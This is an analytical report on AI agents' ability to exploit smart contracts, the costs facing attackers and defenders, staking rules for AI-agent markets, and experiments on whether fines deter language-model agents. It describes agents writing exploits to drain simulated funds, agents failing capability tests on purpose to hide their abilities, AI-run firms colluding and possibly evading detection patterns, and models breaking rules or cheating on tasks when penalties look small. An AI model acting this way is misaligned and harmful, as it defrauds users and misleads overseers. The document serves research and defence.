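In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, published SCONE-bench. It contains 405 smart contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets a private copy of the blockchain, an hour, and a simulated balance of one million ETH or BNB (the currency of Binance's blockchain). The agent succeeds if it writes a program that increases its balance by at least 0.1 ETH or BNB. Few real attackers have a million ETH, but they can often borrow what they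 need through a flash loan.

Ten models, with eight attempts each, together solved 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Since models may have read about some of the thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues separately examined thefts that happened after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of those 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents could solve only 2% of them, for about $5,000.

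Xiao and colleagues estimate that the simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over that year. Two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million total, so much of the growth may reflect when models first managed to exploit them.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with Paradigm, of 117 serious smart contract flaws, most of which auditors had found in public competitions. The benchmark tests agents separately on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse on the other two tasks, with best scores at launch of 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

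OpenAI suggests that agents find it easier to exploit flaws than to find them, because the goal of an exploit is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When they search for flaws, they sometimes stop after finding one. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes EVMBench's original conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

The 71.0% score comes from an exploit test that covers only 24 flaws, as the security company Cantina points out, so it is not an estimate of the share of all contracts that an agent can rob. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than the ones in its test.

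*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real incidents from nine blockchains. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated money across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The cases and scoring differ from EVMbench's, so the lower exploit score doesn't mean that agents got worse. The results were published in June 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so agents can presumably do more now.

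### A search of 2,849 new contracts

A thief doesn't usually know in advance which contracts are faulty. To reproduce this situation, Xiao and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws in October 2025. They chose these from the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain over six months, keeping tokens with recent trades, published code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

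Agents using Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That leaves a profit of $218 before labor costs.

The researchers could not reach the developers of either contract. While they were arranging to rescue the funds in one, an anonymous white-hat hacker (someone who uses flaws to protect people's money) recovered the funds and returned them. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. People were evidently already hunting for flaws like these, so a thief using AI would sometimes find the money already gone.

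The search should become cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the search would cost about $1,040 and earn about $2,660. But the saving may be smaller, because most of the cost comes from contracts in which the agent finds nothing.

Cheaper searches would also make smaller contracts worth checking, but attackers may not gain much from them. About 20,650 tokens met all the researchers' conditions except the $1,000 minimum. If they contain flaws at the same rate as the larger ones, about 14 of them are exploitable, for less than $15,000 altogether. Checking them all at $1.22 each would cost about $25,000. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two finds, but it suggests that attacking the smallest tokens will be unprofitable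 until searches cost far less.

### Why thieves break even before bounty hunters

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) studies the same economics using a system called A1. It lets a language model read a contract, write an exploit, test it on a copy of the blockchain and try again, up to five times. A1 reports an exploit only if it makes money in the test, which avoids most of the false alarms that models otherwise produce.

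Gervais and Zhou tested their agent, A1, with six models on 36 thefts from 2021 to 2025. At least one model reproduced the exploit in 26 cases, for $9.33 million in simulated money, of which $8.59 million came from a single case. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. On a standard set of 27 incidents, A1 solved 17 and ItyFuzz, an older automated tool, solved 10.

They estimate that thieves break even when a typical find is worth $6,000, while defenders need $60,000. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Write C for the cost of checking one contract, ρ for the share of contracts with a usable flaw, and S for the chance that the agent succeeds on a flawed contract. The searcher also pays for all the checks that find nothing, so the average find must be worth at least

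C ÷ (ρ × S).

A run with the strongest model cost $3.59 on average. If one contract in a thousand is flawed and the agent succeeds on about 60% of the flawed ones, an attacker must take roughly $6,000 per successful exploit to break even. The break-even amount for defenders is ten times higher, which would be consistent with a defender earning a bounty of 10% of the money at risk.

The gap therefore comes from the size of the reward, not from any technical advantage in attacking. The same assumptions give different thresholds for other rewards:

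| Who pays for the search | What a find is worth to them | Sum at risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A thief | All of the money at risk | $6,000 |
| A bounty hunter paid 10% | A tenth of it | $60,000 |
| A bounty hunter paid 50% | Half of it | $12,000 |
| A developer checking their own contract | All of it, as a loss avoided | $6,000 |

A developer has as much reason as a thief to look for a flaw if someone would otherwise exploit it and the developer would bear the loss. Often the users bear the loss, so the developer has less reason to pay for a check.

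These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of finding a flaw. In the search of new contracts, running GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each flaw it found, so a flaw worth less than a third of Gervais and Zhou's $6,000 threshold could cover the cost.

### Losses in 2026 and the evidence of AI use

Losses from crypto hacks reached $8.74 billion by early November 2026, compared with $2.51 billion in 2025, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*. Totals vary by source, and The Record reports that Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion for 2025. The Binance theft accounts for about $6.3 billion of the 2026 total. Without the largest theft of each year, Francis's figures would still rise from about $1.0 billion in 2025 to about $2.4 billion in 2026.

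Most of this money did not go to people who had found a flaw in a smart contract. Binance described a campaign that began in June and used fake job interviews and malicious downloads (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). Drift's attackers tricked keyholders, and the KelpDAO thieves got past a bridge that relied on a single verifier. The security firm CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses in November, of which $207.6 million came from 11 wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). Another firm, PeckShield, counted almost the same total from 64 hacks, about half of it from one French bank (CoinLab, 2026, *PeckShield*).

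Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits. This doesn't imply that agents could have stolen more than half of the money, because SCONE-bench leaves out stolen keys and social engineering by design.

Chainalysis has linked AI to four thefts from contracts whose source code was not public. The thefts totaled $36.7 million, according to Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts*. The largest took about $26 million from the computing service Truebit. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the others as Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million).

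The evidence of AI use in these cases is circumstantial. Without the source code, a thief has to work from a rough reconstruction of the program, which people read slowly but AI can process in bulk. One attacker had also carried out a smaller exploit days earlier, which suggests systematic scanning. But a skilled person with ordinary tools could have done the same, and a blockchain doesn't record who or what designed a transaction. Even if AI found all four flaws, the $36.7 million stolen through them is less than 4% of the more than $1 billion that Chainalysis says thieves took over the same six months.

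AI may matter more for thefts that begin with deceiving people. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive employees, though their view is not a finding from the Binance investigation. The "compromised internal AI tooling" that Binance mentioned was the company's own. In June, one of its engineers had downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance also said it had stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026. If AI lowers the cost of each attempt, attackers can fail many more times and still profit.

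Using AI to find flaws probably explains little of what thieves took in 2026, as sceptics argue, but that record is weak evidence about the next few years. Xiao and colleagues' search already covered its costs with models from 2025, and they found that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complex the code was. A valuable contract may still have a simple flaw because nobody has checked it properly.

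### What cheaper attacks do to the five tools

The agents in these tests acted as ordinary users, who don't need a stake to use a smart contract, so there was nothing to slash. A contract could require a bond from each user, but the bond would have to exceed what the user might steal, which could be everything the contract holds. Hardly anyone would use a lending service on those terms. A bond posted by the developer or auditor is more practical. It wouldn't deter the thief, but it could compensate victims and would give whoever posted it a reason to check the code.

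Tools that reduce the gain from a theft can still work, and at 2025 prices a small reduction was enough. In the search of new contracts, the average exploit earned $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, so recovering about 6% of the money would have made the search unprofitable. If the cost fell by 70%, victims would have to recover about 72%. A clawback that deters thieves now may therefore stop deterring them as searches get cheaper.

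Thefts of less than $2,000 are also unlikely to prompt a clawback. Withdrawal delays may not help much either, because small contracts often seem to have nobody to cancel a suspicious withdrawal, judging by the unreachable developers in Xiao and colleagues' test.

Many exploits work because a software rule meant to make an outcome impossible has a gap, and agents are good at trying thousands of ways to find one. Simple limits are easier to get right. If a contract correctly enforces a payout limit of $10,000 a day, a thief who finds a flaw elsewhere in it can steal no more than that in a day, which gives people time to respond.

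### AI auditing

Developers can run the same agents before they launch a contract. At $1.22 or even $3.59 a run, a check costs almost nothing compared with the money many contracts hold. Developers also know which contract they want to protect, while a thief may have to search thousands. Xiao and colleagues and OpenAI both released their benchmarks partly to help defenders, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for using its models in cyber defence.

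A defender has to find every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one, so an agent that finds 45% of flaws could be very useful to a thief and still leave a developer exposed. Repairs are also hard because they must remove the flaw without breaking anything else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes AI repair systems that adapt to the code instead of relying on fixed templates, but agents still often fail at the repair tasks in EVMbench and *CyberChainBench*.

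Defenders do better if they start early. Gervais and Zhou found that half of the flaws they studied had existed for more than 24 days before thieves used them. With their strongest model, a defender who started as soon as the flaw appeared had a 46.5% chance of finding an exploit before the theft. Starting a week later cut the chance to 21%. (In their summary, they report a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the higher range counts any run that finishes in time, even if it finds nothing.) Xiao and colleagues expect the time between launch and theft to shrink, which would make checks before launch more important.

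### Paying people to report flaws

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, and crypto projects often offer about 10% of the money at risk, up to a limit. If a flaw exposes $1 million, reporting it at that rate pays $100,000, while a thief might get the whole million. Somebody who cares only about money will report the flaw only if the expected costs of theft, including arrest and laundering, exceed $900,000.

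Bounties therefore work better alongside the other tools. If a withdrawal delay would stop three in four thefts, the expected gain falls to $250,000, and the other costs of theft only need to exceed $150,000. A larger bounty also lowers that threshold and lets honest searchers afford to check smaller contracts. But projects have to pay for it, and a very large bounty might tempt an employee to plant a flaw for a friend to report.

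A bounty also needs somebody to offer it. The developers of the two contracts in Xiao and colleagues' test could not be reached, so a person who found the flaws could expect to earn nothing by reporting them. AI also makes bounties harder to run, because people can use it to write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and a project has to check each one. Requiring an exploit that works in simulation, as A1 does, would remove most of the false reports.

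Safe-harbour agreements are meant to protect people who try to rescue money during a theft. A rescuer may have to use the same flaw as the thief to move the money first, which could look like a crime. SEAL, the volunteer team that helped with the mETH Protocol recovery, has drafted an agreement that projects can adopt in advance. The project promises not to take legal action against rescuers who follow its rules and return the money promptly, and it sets their reward beforehand. The agreement covers only attacks that are under way or about to happen, so it doesn't permit people to break into contracts at will. It also can't bind prosecutors, who charged Avraham Eisenberg despite a similar promise from Mango Markets' token holders.

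Some projects offer a "bounty" only after a theft. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the trading service Chainflip offered a thief 10% for returning the money and threatened to involve the police. By then the thief had passed the funds through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. Such offers may be the victims' best remaining option, but they weaken the incentive to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. If returning stolen money pays the same 10% as reporting the flaw, a thief can take everything and decide later whether to give it back.

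## Staking rules proposed for markets of AI agents

A market can require an AI agent to deposit a stake before giving it any work, whereas a thief can exploit a smart contract without depositing anything. Researchers and companies proposed several such staking rules in 2026, but most have not been implemented.

### What Ethereum's standards for agents enforce

Two Ethereum standards cover how agents identify themselves and get paid for jobs. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the three public registries provided by one of them, ERC-8004, which dates from August 2025. The identity registry gives each agent a token that records which address controls it. The reputation registry lets clients publish ratings but doesn't specify how to combine them into a score. The validation registry holds other evidence, such as hardware-backed proof of the environment an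 agent runs in. The registries don't have to reveal who owns an agent, and the owner can usually abandon one identity and register another cheaply.

*ERC-8183*, a February draft by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), sets rules for jobs. The client puts the budget in escrow, the provider submits work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. Only the evaluator can mark a job as completed. If the job expires first, the client gets a refund. CryptoSlate notes that this is narrower than the standard's title, "Agentic Commerce", implies.

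The escrow protects the client's payment, but the provider stakes nothing. A participant in the public discussion thread *ERC-8183*, who was presenting a bonding system called AgentBond, pointed out that an agent that does bad work under the standard risks only not being paid. That risk may be enough of a deterrent when the client loses only time, but not when the agent can damage something worth far more than its fee.

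People use the standards, but for very small sums. The jobs ASPERN had counted by late October averaged roughly $2.40 each. Ethernal's *The Commerce Layer* reports that one company, Virtuals Protocol, had tracked over $3 million in payments among more than 3,400 agents before the standard existed. That exceeds ASPERN's later total for all agents, so the two totals must cover different things.

Clients rarely use the optional checks. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) cites a participant in the discussion who found 12 requests to resolve a job among 96,475 registered agents. Moonbeam concludes that people skip any check they are free to skip, and that payment should be released only when the work is checked. Moonbeam is developing guarantees for agent jobs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The low number could also mean that clients don't think a $2.40 job is worth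 disputing.

### The stake AgentCity would require

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a market in which agents bid for tasks and post a stake for each task they win. They calculate the minimum stake as

s_min = V_m ÷ (P_eff × slash_rate).

Here s_min is the stake for one task, V_m is the value of the whole project, P_eff is the chance that the market detects cheating, and slash_rate is the share of the stake it then takes. The formula is Becker's condition with the penalty written as a fraction of a deposit. It assumes an agent could steal the project's entire value through a single task. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the resulting stake in case the estimate of P_eff is wrong.

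In the main example, the project is worth $100,000 and the market takes 33% of a cheating agent's stake. To catch cheating, several agents do the same task and the market compares their results. Each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, so adding agents makes detection more likely.

| Agents doing the same task | Chance of detection | Minimum stake | With the threefold margin | Daily cost of locking up the minimum |
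|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.5% | $376,259 | $1,128,778 | $103 |
| 5 | 93.4% | $324,293 | $972,878 | $89 |
| 7 | 97.8% | $309,819 | $929,456 | $85 |

The daily cost is the interest an agent gives up at 10% a year, since honest agents get the stake back. (One sentence in the paper describes the $376,259 as including the threefold margin, but its tables show that it doesn't.)

Ruan and Zhang recommend five agents for projects of this size. A cheat is then caught 93.4% of the time and loses about $107,000 when caught, so the average loss just equals the $100,000 gain from cheating.

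The stake is more than three times the sum at risk, mainly because the market seizes only a third of it when an agent cheats. Seizing all of a $107,000 stake would deter the same cheating equally well and tie up only a third as much money. The larger stake allows harsher penalties for worse offences, but honest agents have to lock up an extra $217,000.

Running an AI model on a task typically costs between 10 cents and $1, so $89 a day is large by comparison. Ruan and Zhang concede that only agents with cheap capital could afford such work, which might concentrate it among rich incumbents. They suggest letting small agents pool their stakes, but leave the details to later research.

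However, $89 a day is a low price for securing $100,000, at less than 0.1%. The harder part is having $324,000 to stake. The formula also works for small jobs, at least in theory. A $10 job would need a stake of about $32, which costs less than a cent a day to lock up. Paying five agents to do the same work could cost up to $5, so for small jobs, checking the work is a bigger expense than locking up the stake.

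### Ten false identities

AgentCity also requires a registration stake for each identity, equal to 10% of the project's value. For a $100,000 project, an attacker who wants ten false identities must lock up $100,000, or $300,000 with the threefold margin. Ruan and Zhang call this the cost of the attack. But agents can withdraw the registration stake when they leave, so an attacker who escapes detection pays only the interest, about $27 a day on $100,000. The capital for Sproul's 380 Ethereum validators was recoverable in the same way.

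False identities help an attacker because the checks depend on a majority vote. If three of the five agents doing a task collude, they outvote the other two and the chance of detection falls to zero. The formula allows for this, but it gives each agent an independent 12% chance of being willing to cheat, so a dishonest majority turns up only about 1.4% of the time. Agents with the same owner are not independent. If an attacker ran ten of the 20 available agents and the market picked five at random, the attacker would have a majority half the time. A larger stake wouldn't help, since nobody would detect the cheating.

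Ruan and Zhang assume that 90% of agents would cheat in an open system with no stake, and that a registration stake, worth about $2.50 in their test version, cuts this to 12%. They say that the 90% and 12% figures are not based on data. They calculate that if agents respond half as strongly to the stake, the chance of detection with three agents falls from about 80% to 60%, and the minimum stake rises to $509,119.

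AI agents may also make the same mistakes as each other. If all three agents run the same model and always reach the same verdict, the chance of detection drops to 48% and the stake has to rise to $631,145. Ruan and Zhang would reduce this risk by mixing models from different companies. They also accept that some manipulation would get past every check they propose, and no stake is large enough to deter it.

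A panel of seven people makes the final decision on penalties, and each of them posts $14,286. Ruan and Zhang argue that this makes bribery irrational, because buying the five votes needed would cost about $71,000. But in their worst case, an attacker could take the full $100,000 and keep about $29,000 after paying the bribes. With the threefold margin, five votes would cost about $214,000, which would make the attack unprofitable.

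AgentCity also ties every agent to a human owner, who bears the penalties. If somebody verified the owners, false identities would be much harder to use, but the market would be less open.

Ruan and Zhang describe all their claims as hypotheses, and their main experiments, with 200 agents, were still running when they published. Those experiments replace the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, so they can't show how human judges would behave. The stakes in the test version are worth $5 or less and, by Ruan and Zhang's calculation, would deter only thefts of up to about ten cents.

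### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

A dishonest agent can also lose its reputation, which is worth money because good ratings bring in more work. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that repeatedly chooses between preserving its reputation and stealing part of what clients have entrusted to it. After stealing, the agent starts again with a poor record or a new name.

In the paper's baseline example, an agent handles $1,000 of business in each period, earns 6% of it in fees and could steal 70% of it. If the agent counts a dollar in the next period as worth 90 cents now, an endless income of $60 per period is worth $600 today. Stealing brings in $700 immediately, so the agent steals. A more patient agent, which counts the next period's dollar as worth 95 cents, values the same income at $1,200 and stays honest.

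That comparison leaves out the possibility that the patient agent steals and returns under a new name, which would add the new identity's value to the $700 from theft. If that value exceeds $500 after setup costs, the patient agent steals too. Cheap registration and a quick route to good ratings both make a new identity more valuable. Gatta and colleagues don't model fake ratings, which would probably make the problem worse.

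A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer to hire. It increases the agent's future income, but also the amount that clients trust it with now. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. Write θ for the share of the business that the agent could steal, f for its fee as a share of the business, and β for the value today of a dollar in the next period. The temptation to steal grows with reputation when

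θ > f ÷ (1 − β).

For the impatient agent, 0.7 is greater than 0.6, so each improvement in its ratings makes theft more attractive. Clients may be creating this incentive by giving their largest jobs to the agent with the best record.

How much of its reputation an agent keeps after a theft also matters. One bad review may barely change the average rating of an agent with thousands of good ones, so it can go on attracting work. In the model, theft is generally profitable in fewer situations when a thief has to rebuild its reputation from nothing. A market could require this by recording proven thefts separately from ordinary bad reviews.

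A stake can make honesty pay better than theft. If the impatient agent has to stake 20% of the business it handles, theft earns it $500 instead of $700. Locking up that $200 costs 3% per period, which reduces its honest income from $60 to $54 per period. That income is worth $540 today, slightly more than theft would earn. A 10% stake would be too small, since theft would earn $600 and honesty $570. These figures assume that the market always catches the thief, so a real stake would have to be larger.

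Gatta and colleagues prove that a higher stake never makes an honest agent put in more effort and can make it put in less. In their model, good work pays off later by attracting more business. The cost of locking up a stake, such as the $6 above, makes that business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work for it. They recommend the smallest stake that still deters theft and suggest paying interest on the locked money. They don't estimate how much quality would suffer, and the effect should be small where locking up money costs little.

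Their proof covers only cases in which the fee exceeds the cost of the stake. AgentCity's figures suggest that, with the stake costing $89 a day, an agent earning a 1% fee on a $100,000 job would lose money if the job lasted longer than about 11 days.

### Agents that hide their abilities

More capable agents can do more damage, so a market might demand larger stakes from them, but it would have to know which agents they are. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rules for an AI agent when its aims and abilities are unknown. It assumes that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

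Their first result is that if a rule achieves some outcome while agents misrepresent themselves, another rule can achieve the same outcome while giving every agent a reason to report its aims and abilities truthfully and do what the rule recommends. A designer can therefore consider only rules of the second kind without giving up any achievable outcome. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because some outcomes can be impossible to achieve when agents are able to hide their abilities.

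For example, suppose a marketplace tests agents and then sets a spending limit for each. If the more capable agents also have better aims, the marketplace might want to allow them $800 and everyone else $600. Capable agents have no reason to fail the test on purpose, and the others can't pass it, so the marketplace does as well as if it had known everything about the agents.

If more capable agents have worse aims, the marketplace would want to set lower limits for higher test scores, but a capable agent offered $600 would then fail the test on purpose to get $800. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when aims get steadily worse with ability, testing adds nothing, and the marketplace does best by setting the same limit for every agent. Their model is much simpler than a real market, with one number for an agent's ability and one for how far its aims differ from the designer's.

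If an agent that passes the hardest capability test has to post a $300,000 stake and one that fails has to post $30,000, a capable agent planning a theft will fail on purpose. AgentCity avoids this problem by basing the stake on the value of the job, so the market doesn't need to know what the agent can do.

Bergemann and colleagues are more optimistic about groups of agents. If the agents hold different beliefs about one another, a designer can use their reports on each other to bring about any outcome, but only with rewards that cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit. A developer can come close to that by changing a score during training, but a market operator has to pay real money and can take only what an agent has deposited.

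The rules also make good behaviour a stable outcome but not the only possible one. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work, which is a serious gap if one owner runs many of the agents. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, raises the further concern that the model is static. It suggests learning from electricity markets in which the price changes every few minutes and automatically discourages devices from drawing too much power.

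### Who should receive a forfeited bond

When an agent forfeits a bond, the market can destroy the money, keep it or give it to the victim. Moonbeam reports that the designs under discussion for ERC-8183 in September 2026 would destroy it, as Ethereum does with slashed stakes. AgentBond would pay the client instead.

Moonbeam also proposes paying the bond to the victim, up to the amount of damage that a judge has confirmed, so that nobody profits from being a victim. Burning the bond punishes the provider but leaves the client with the loss. Moonbeam adds that the prospect of compensation lets clients hire strangers instead of sticking to agents they already know. In Moonbeam's design, the provider's deposit must exceed the value of the job, and the client pays a premium for the guarantee. The contracts were not yet in operation.

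The best argument for burning the bond is that it gives nobody a reason to make a false accusation. Under ERC-8183, a client who bribes the evaluator can already get a refund for good work. If the client could also collect the provider's bond, the bribe would be worth more. Moonbeam's limit helps only if whoever assesses the damage is honest. A thief who has harmed many people could also use a second account, or Sybil identity, to pose as one of the victims and recover part of the bond.

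Capping the victim's compensation shouldn't also cap the culprit's penalty. Suppose a provider gains $100 by causing $100 of damage and gets caught half the time. The penalty has to exceed $200 to deter cheating, but the victim is owed only $100. If the provider gets the rest of the bond back, cheating remains profitable. Paying the victim for the damage and burning the rest would preserve the full penalty. In AgentCity's example, a cheat who takes $100,000 loses about $107,000, so the amount burned would be small.

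AgentCity sends half of each forfeited stake to an insurance pool and half to the market's treasury. The pool could help victims whose losses exceed the culprit's stake. The treasury's share is harder to justify. Ruan and Zhang estimate that the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and spend $98,700, partly on rewards for people who help govern the market. Those people would have a financial reason to find more offences.

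An evaluator's verdict becomes more valuable when a bond depends on it, whoever gets the money. One proposal in the discussion thread *ERC-8183* would require evaluators to post stakes too, and would choose them partly at random so that clients can't pick a friendly one. Its proponent accepts that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. A related draft, ERC-8210, would let people claim compensation for an evaluator's mistake. A later reply in *ERC-8183* suggests treating the slashing of an evaluator's stake as evidence for such a claim.

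These proposals still need someone to decide that the evaluator was wrong. That becomes harder when one agent's output feeds into another's job, because a mistake may not be noticed until several jobs later. In *ERC-8183*, the person presenting ERC-8210 concedes that it isn't a perfect solution for long chains of jobs. Each extra judge also has to be paid, and the average job is worth only about $2.40.

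## Experiments on whether penalties change what AI agents do

AgentCity's stake formula, like Becker's condition, assumes that an agent facing a large enough expected loss will behave. Researchers began testing this in 2025 and 2026 on agents built on language models, nearly always with simulated money. Many agents responded to penalties, but the response varied so much between models, and between wordings of the same rule, that a formula would predict it poorly.

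### Fines for collusion in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two AI-run firms in a simulated market with two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could still collude by dividing the market, so that each left one product to its rival and sold the other at a higher price.

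Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) ran the firms, each competing against a copy of itself or against another model. The first version of the market had no rule against collusion. The second added a written ban on collusion to each firm's instructions. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division and issued public warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm. Each version ran 90 times.

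| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Enforced fines | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

The ban had very little effect on collusion, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more under the ban than without it. Fines reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. But the threat of fines alone was not enough, since the program issued 427 fines and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction.

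These fines were probably well above what Becker's condition requires. A firm that is sure to lose 35% of its profit gains from colluding only if collusion raises its profit by more than 54%. Average profit was only about 19% higher with no rule than with fines.

It's harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms in the third version also received a notice every round with their own and their rival's current status and advice on how to recover, such as diversifying across products. The main comparison has no group that received these notices without the fines. The program also looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so a firm that learned to avoid those patterns would look competitive even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming.

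### What the slashing simulation measures

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly large effect from slashing, but its simulation of 100 participants doesn't test deterrence, because the attackers follow a script. They earn a good reputation by writing code, then move to security reviews and deliver bad ones.

With slashing, 2.9% of attacks succeeded and the attackers lost 80% of what they put in. Without it, 33.3% succeeded and the attackers made a 566% return. The attackers were scripted to keep attacking however much they lost. They succeeded less often with slashing because proof of fraud lowered their reputation as well as their stake, so clients stopped choosing them. The success rate therefore measures how well the system keeps known cheats away from clients, and the return measures whether an attack would be profitable, but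 neither measures whether an AI agent would decide against attacking.

The return is still useful for setting a stake. Attackers made a 9% return when only a quarter of the bad reviews produced proof of fraud, but lost 52% when half did.

The system also wrongly flagged about 55% of honest participants, which Zhang and colleagues say makes it unready for real use. False alarms this frequent are unfair and weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose cheating gains 100 and everyone the system flags loses the same stake. If the system catches 95% of cheats and flags no honest participants, a stake of about 105 removes the profit from cheating. If it also flags 55% of honest participants, cheating raises the chance of losing the stake by only 40 percentage points, so the stake has to be about 250.

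### When a small fine is worse than none

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation called for a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the penalty, from a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit to a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

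| Model | Rule worded as a command, no fine mentioned | Command, small and unlikely fine | Rule worded as optional, large and likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. But the drops for Gemini and Gemma are far too large to be due to chance.

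A buyer who cares only about money would break the rule under the small fine, because spending $2,400 to avoid a small chance of losing $2,400 makes no sense. Yet the same models obeyed when the prompt didn't mention a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price. A simpler explanation is that models may behave as if penalties are serious unless the prompt shows that they aren't. Either way, a market that advertises a tiny stake could get worse behaviour from some models than one that simply forbids the harm.

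Gemini failed differently in the last column. With a $7,200 fine, following the rule is cheaper whenever the chance of an audit is above one in three, and a "likely" audit surely meets that threshold. Yet Gemini chose an uncertified supplier 82% of the time. It seems to have acted on the permission in the wording instead of comparing the costs.

When the rule was stated neutrally and the fine was small, telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Under the same rule and fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when an employee claimed an urgent deadline.

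*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories of human crime to AI models that cheat on tasks, also found that a penalty's effect depends on the model. A deterrent cue reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen. Those two had most often cited deterrence when they explained why they refused to cheat, so an agent's explanation of what restrains it may be unreliable.

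Agents can also misjudge how to avoid a penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a simulated merchant lost reputation only if complaints rose above a tolerated level. The researchers told an AI merchant to lie just enough to stay within that level. It lied far too much, and the penalty destroyed its reputation as designed, but its customers still suffered much more harm than if it had stayed within the tolerated level.

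### Agents with other motives

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate or steal from one another, or burn down buildings. The paper compared four versions of the town. One had no enforcement, two punished proven crimes, and in the fourth, software refused every attempted crime. In the first version with punishment, the chance of proving a reported crime matched real clearance rates in New South Wales, such as 21% for theft. In the second, signed records made proof certain.

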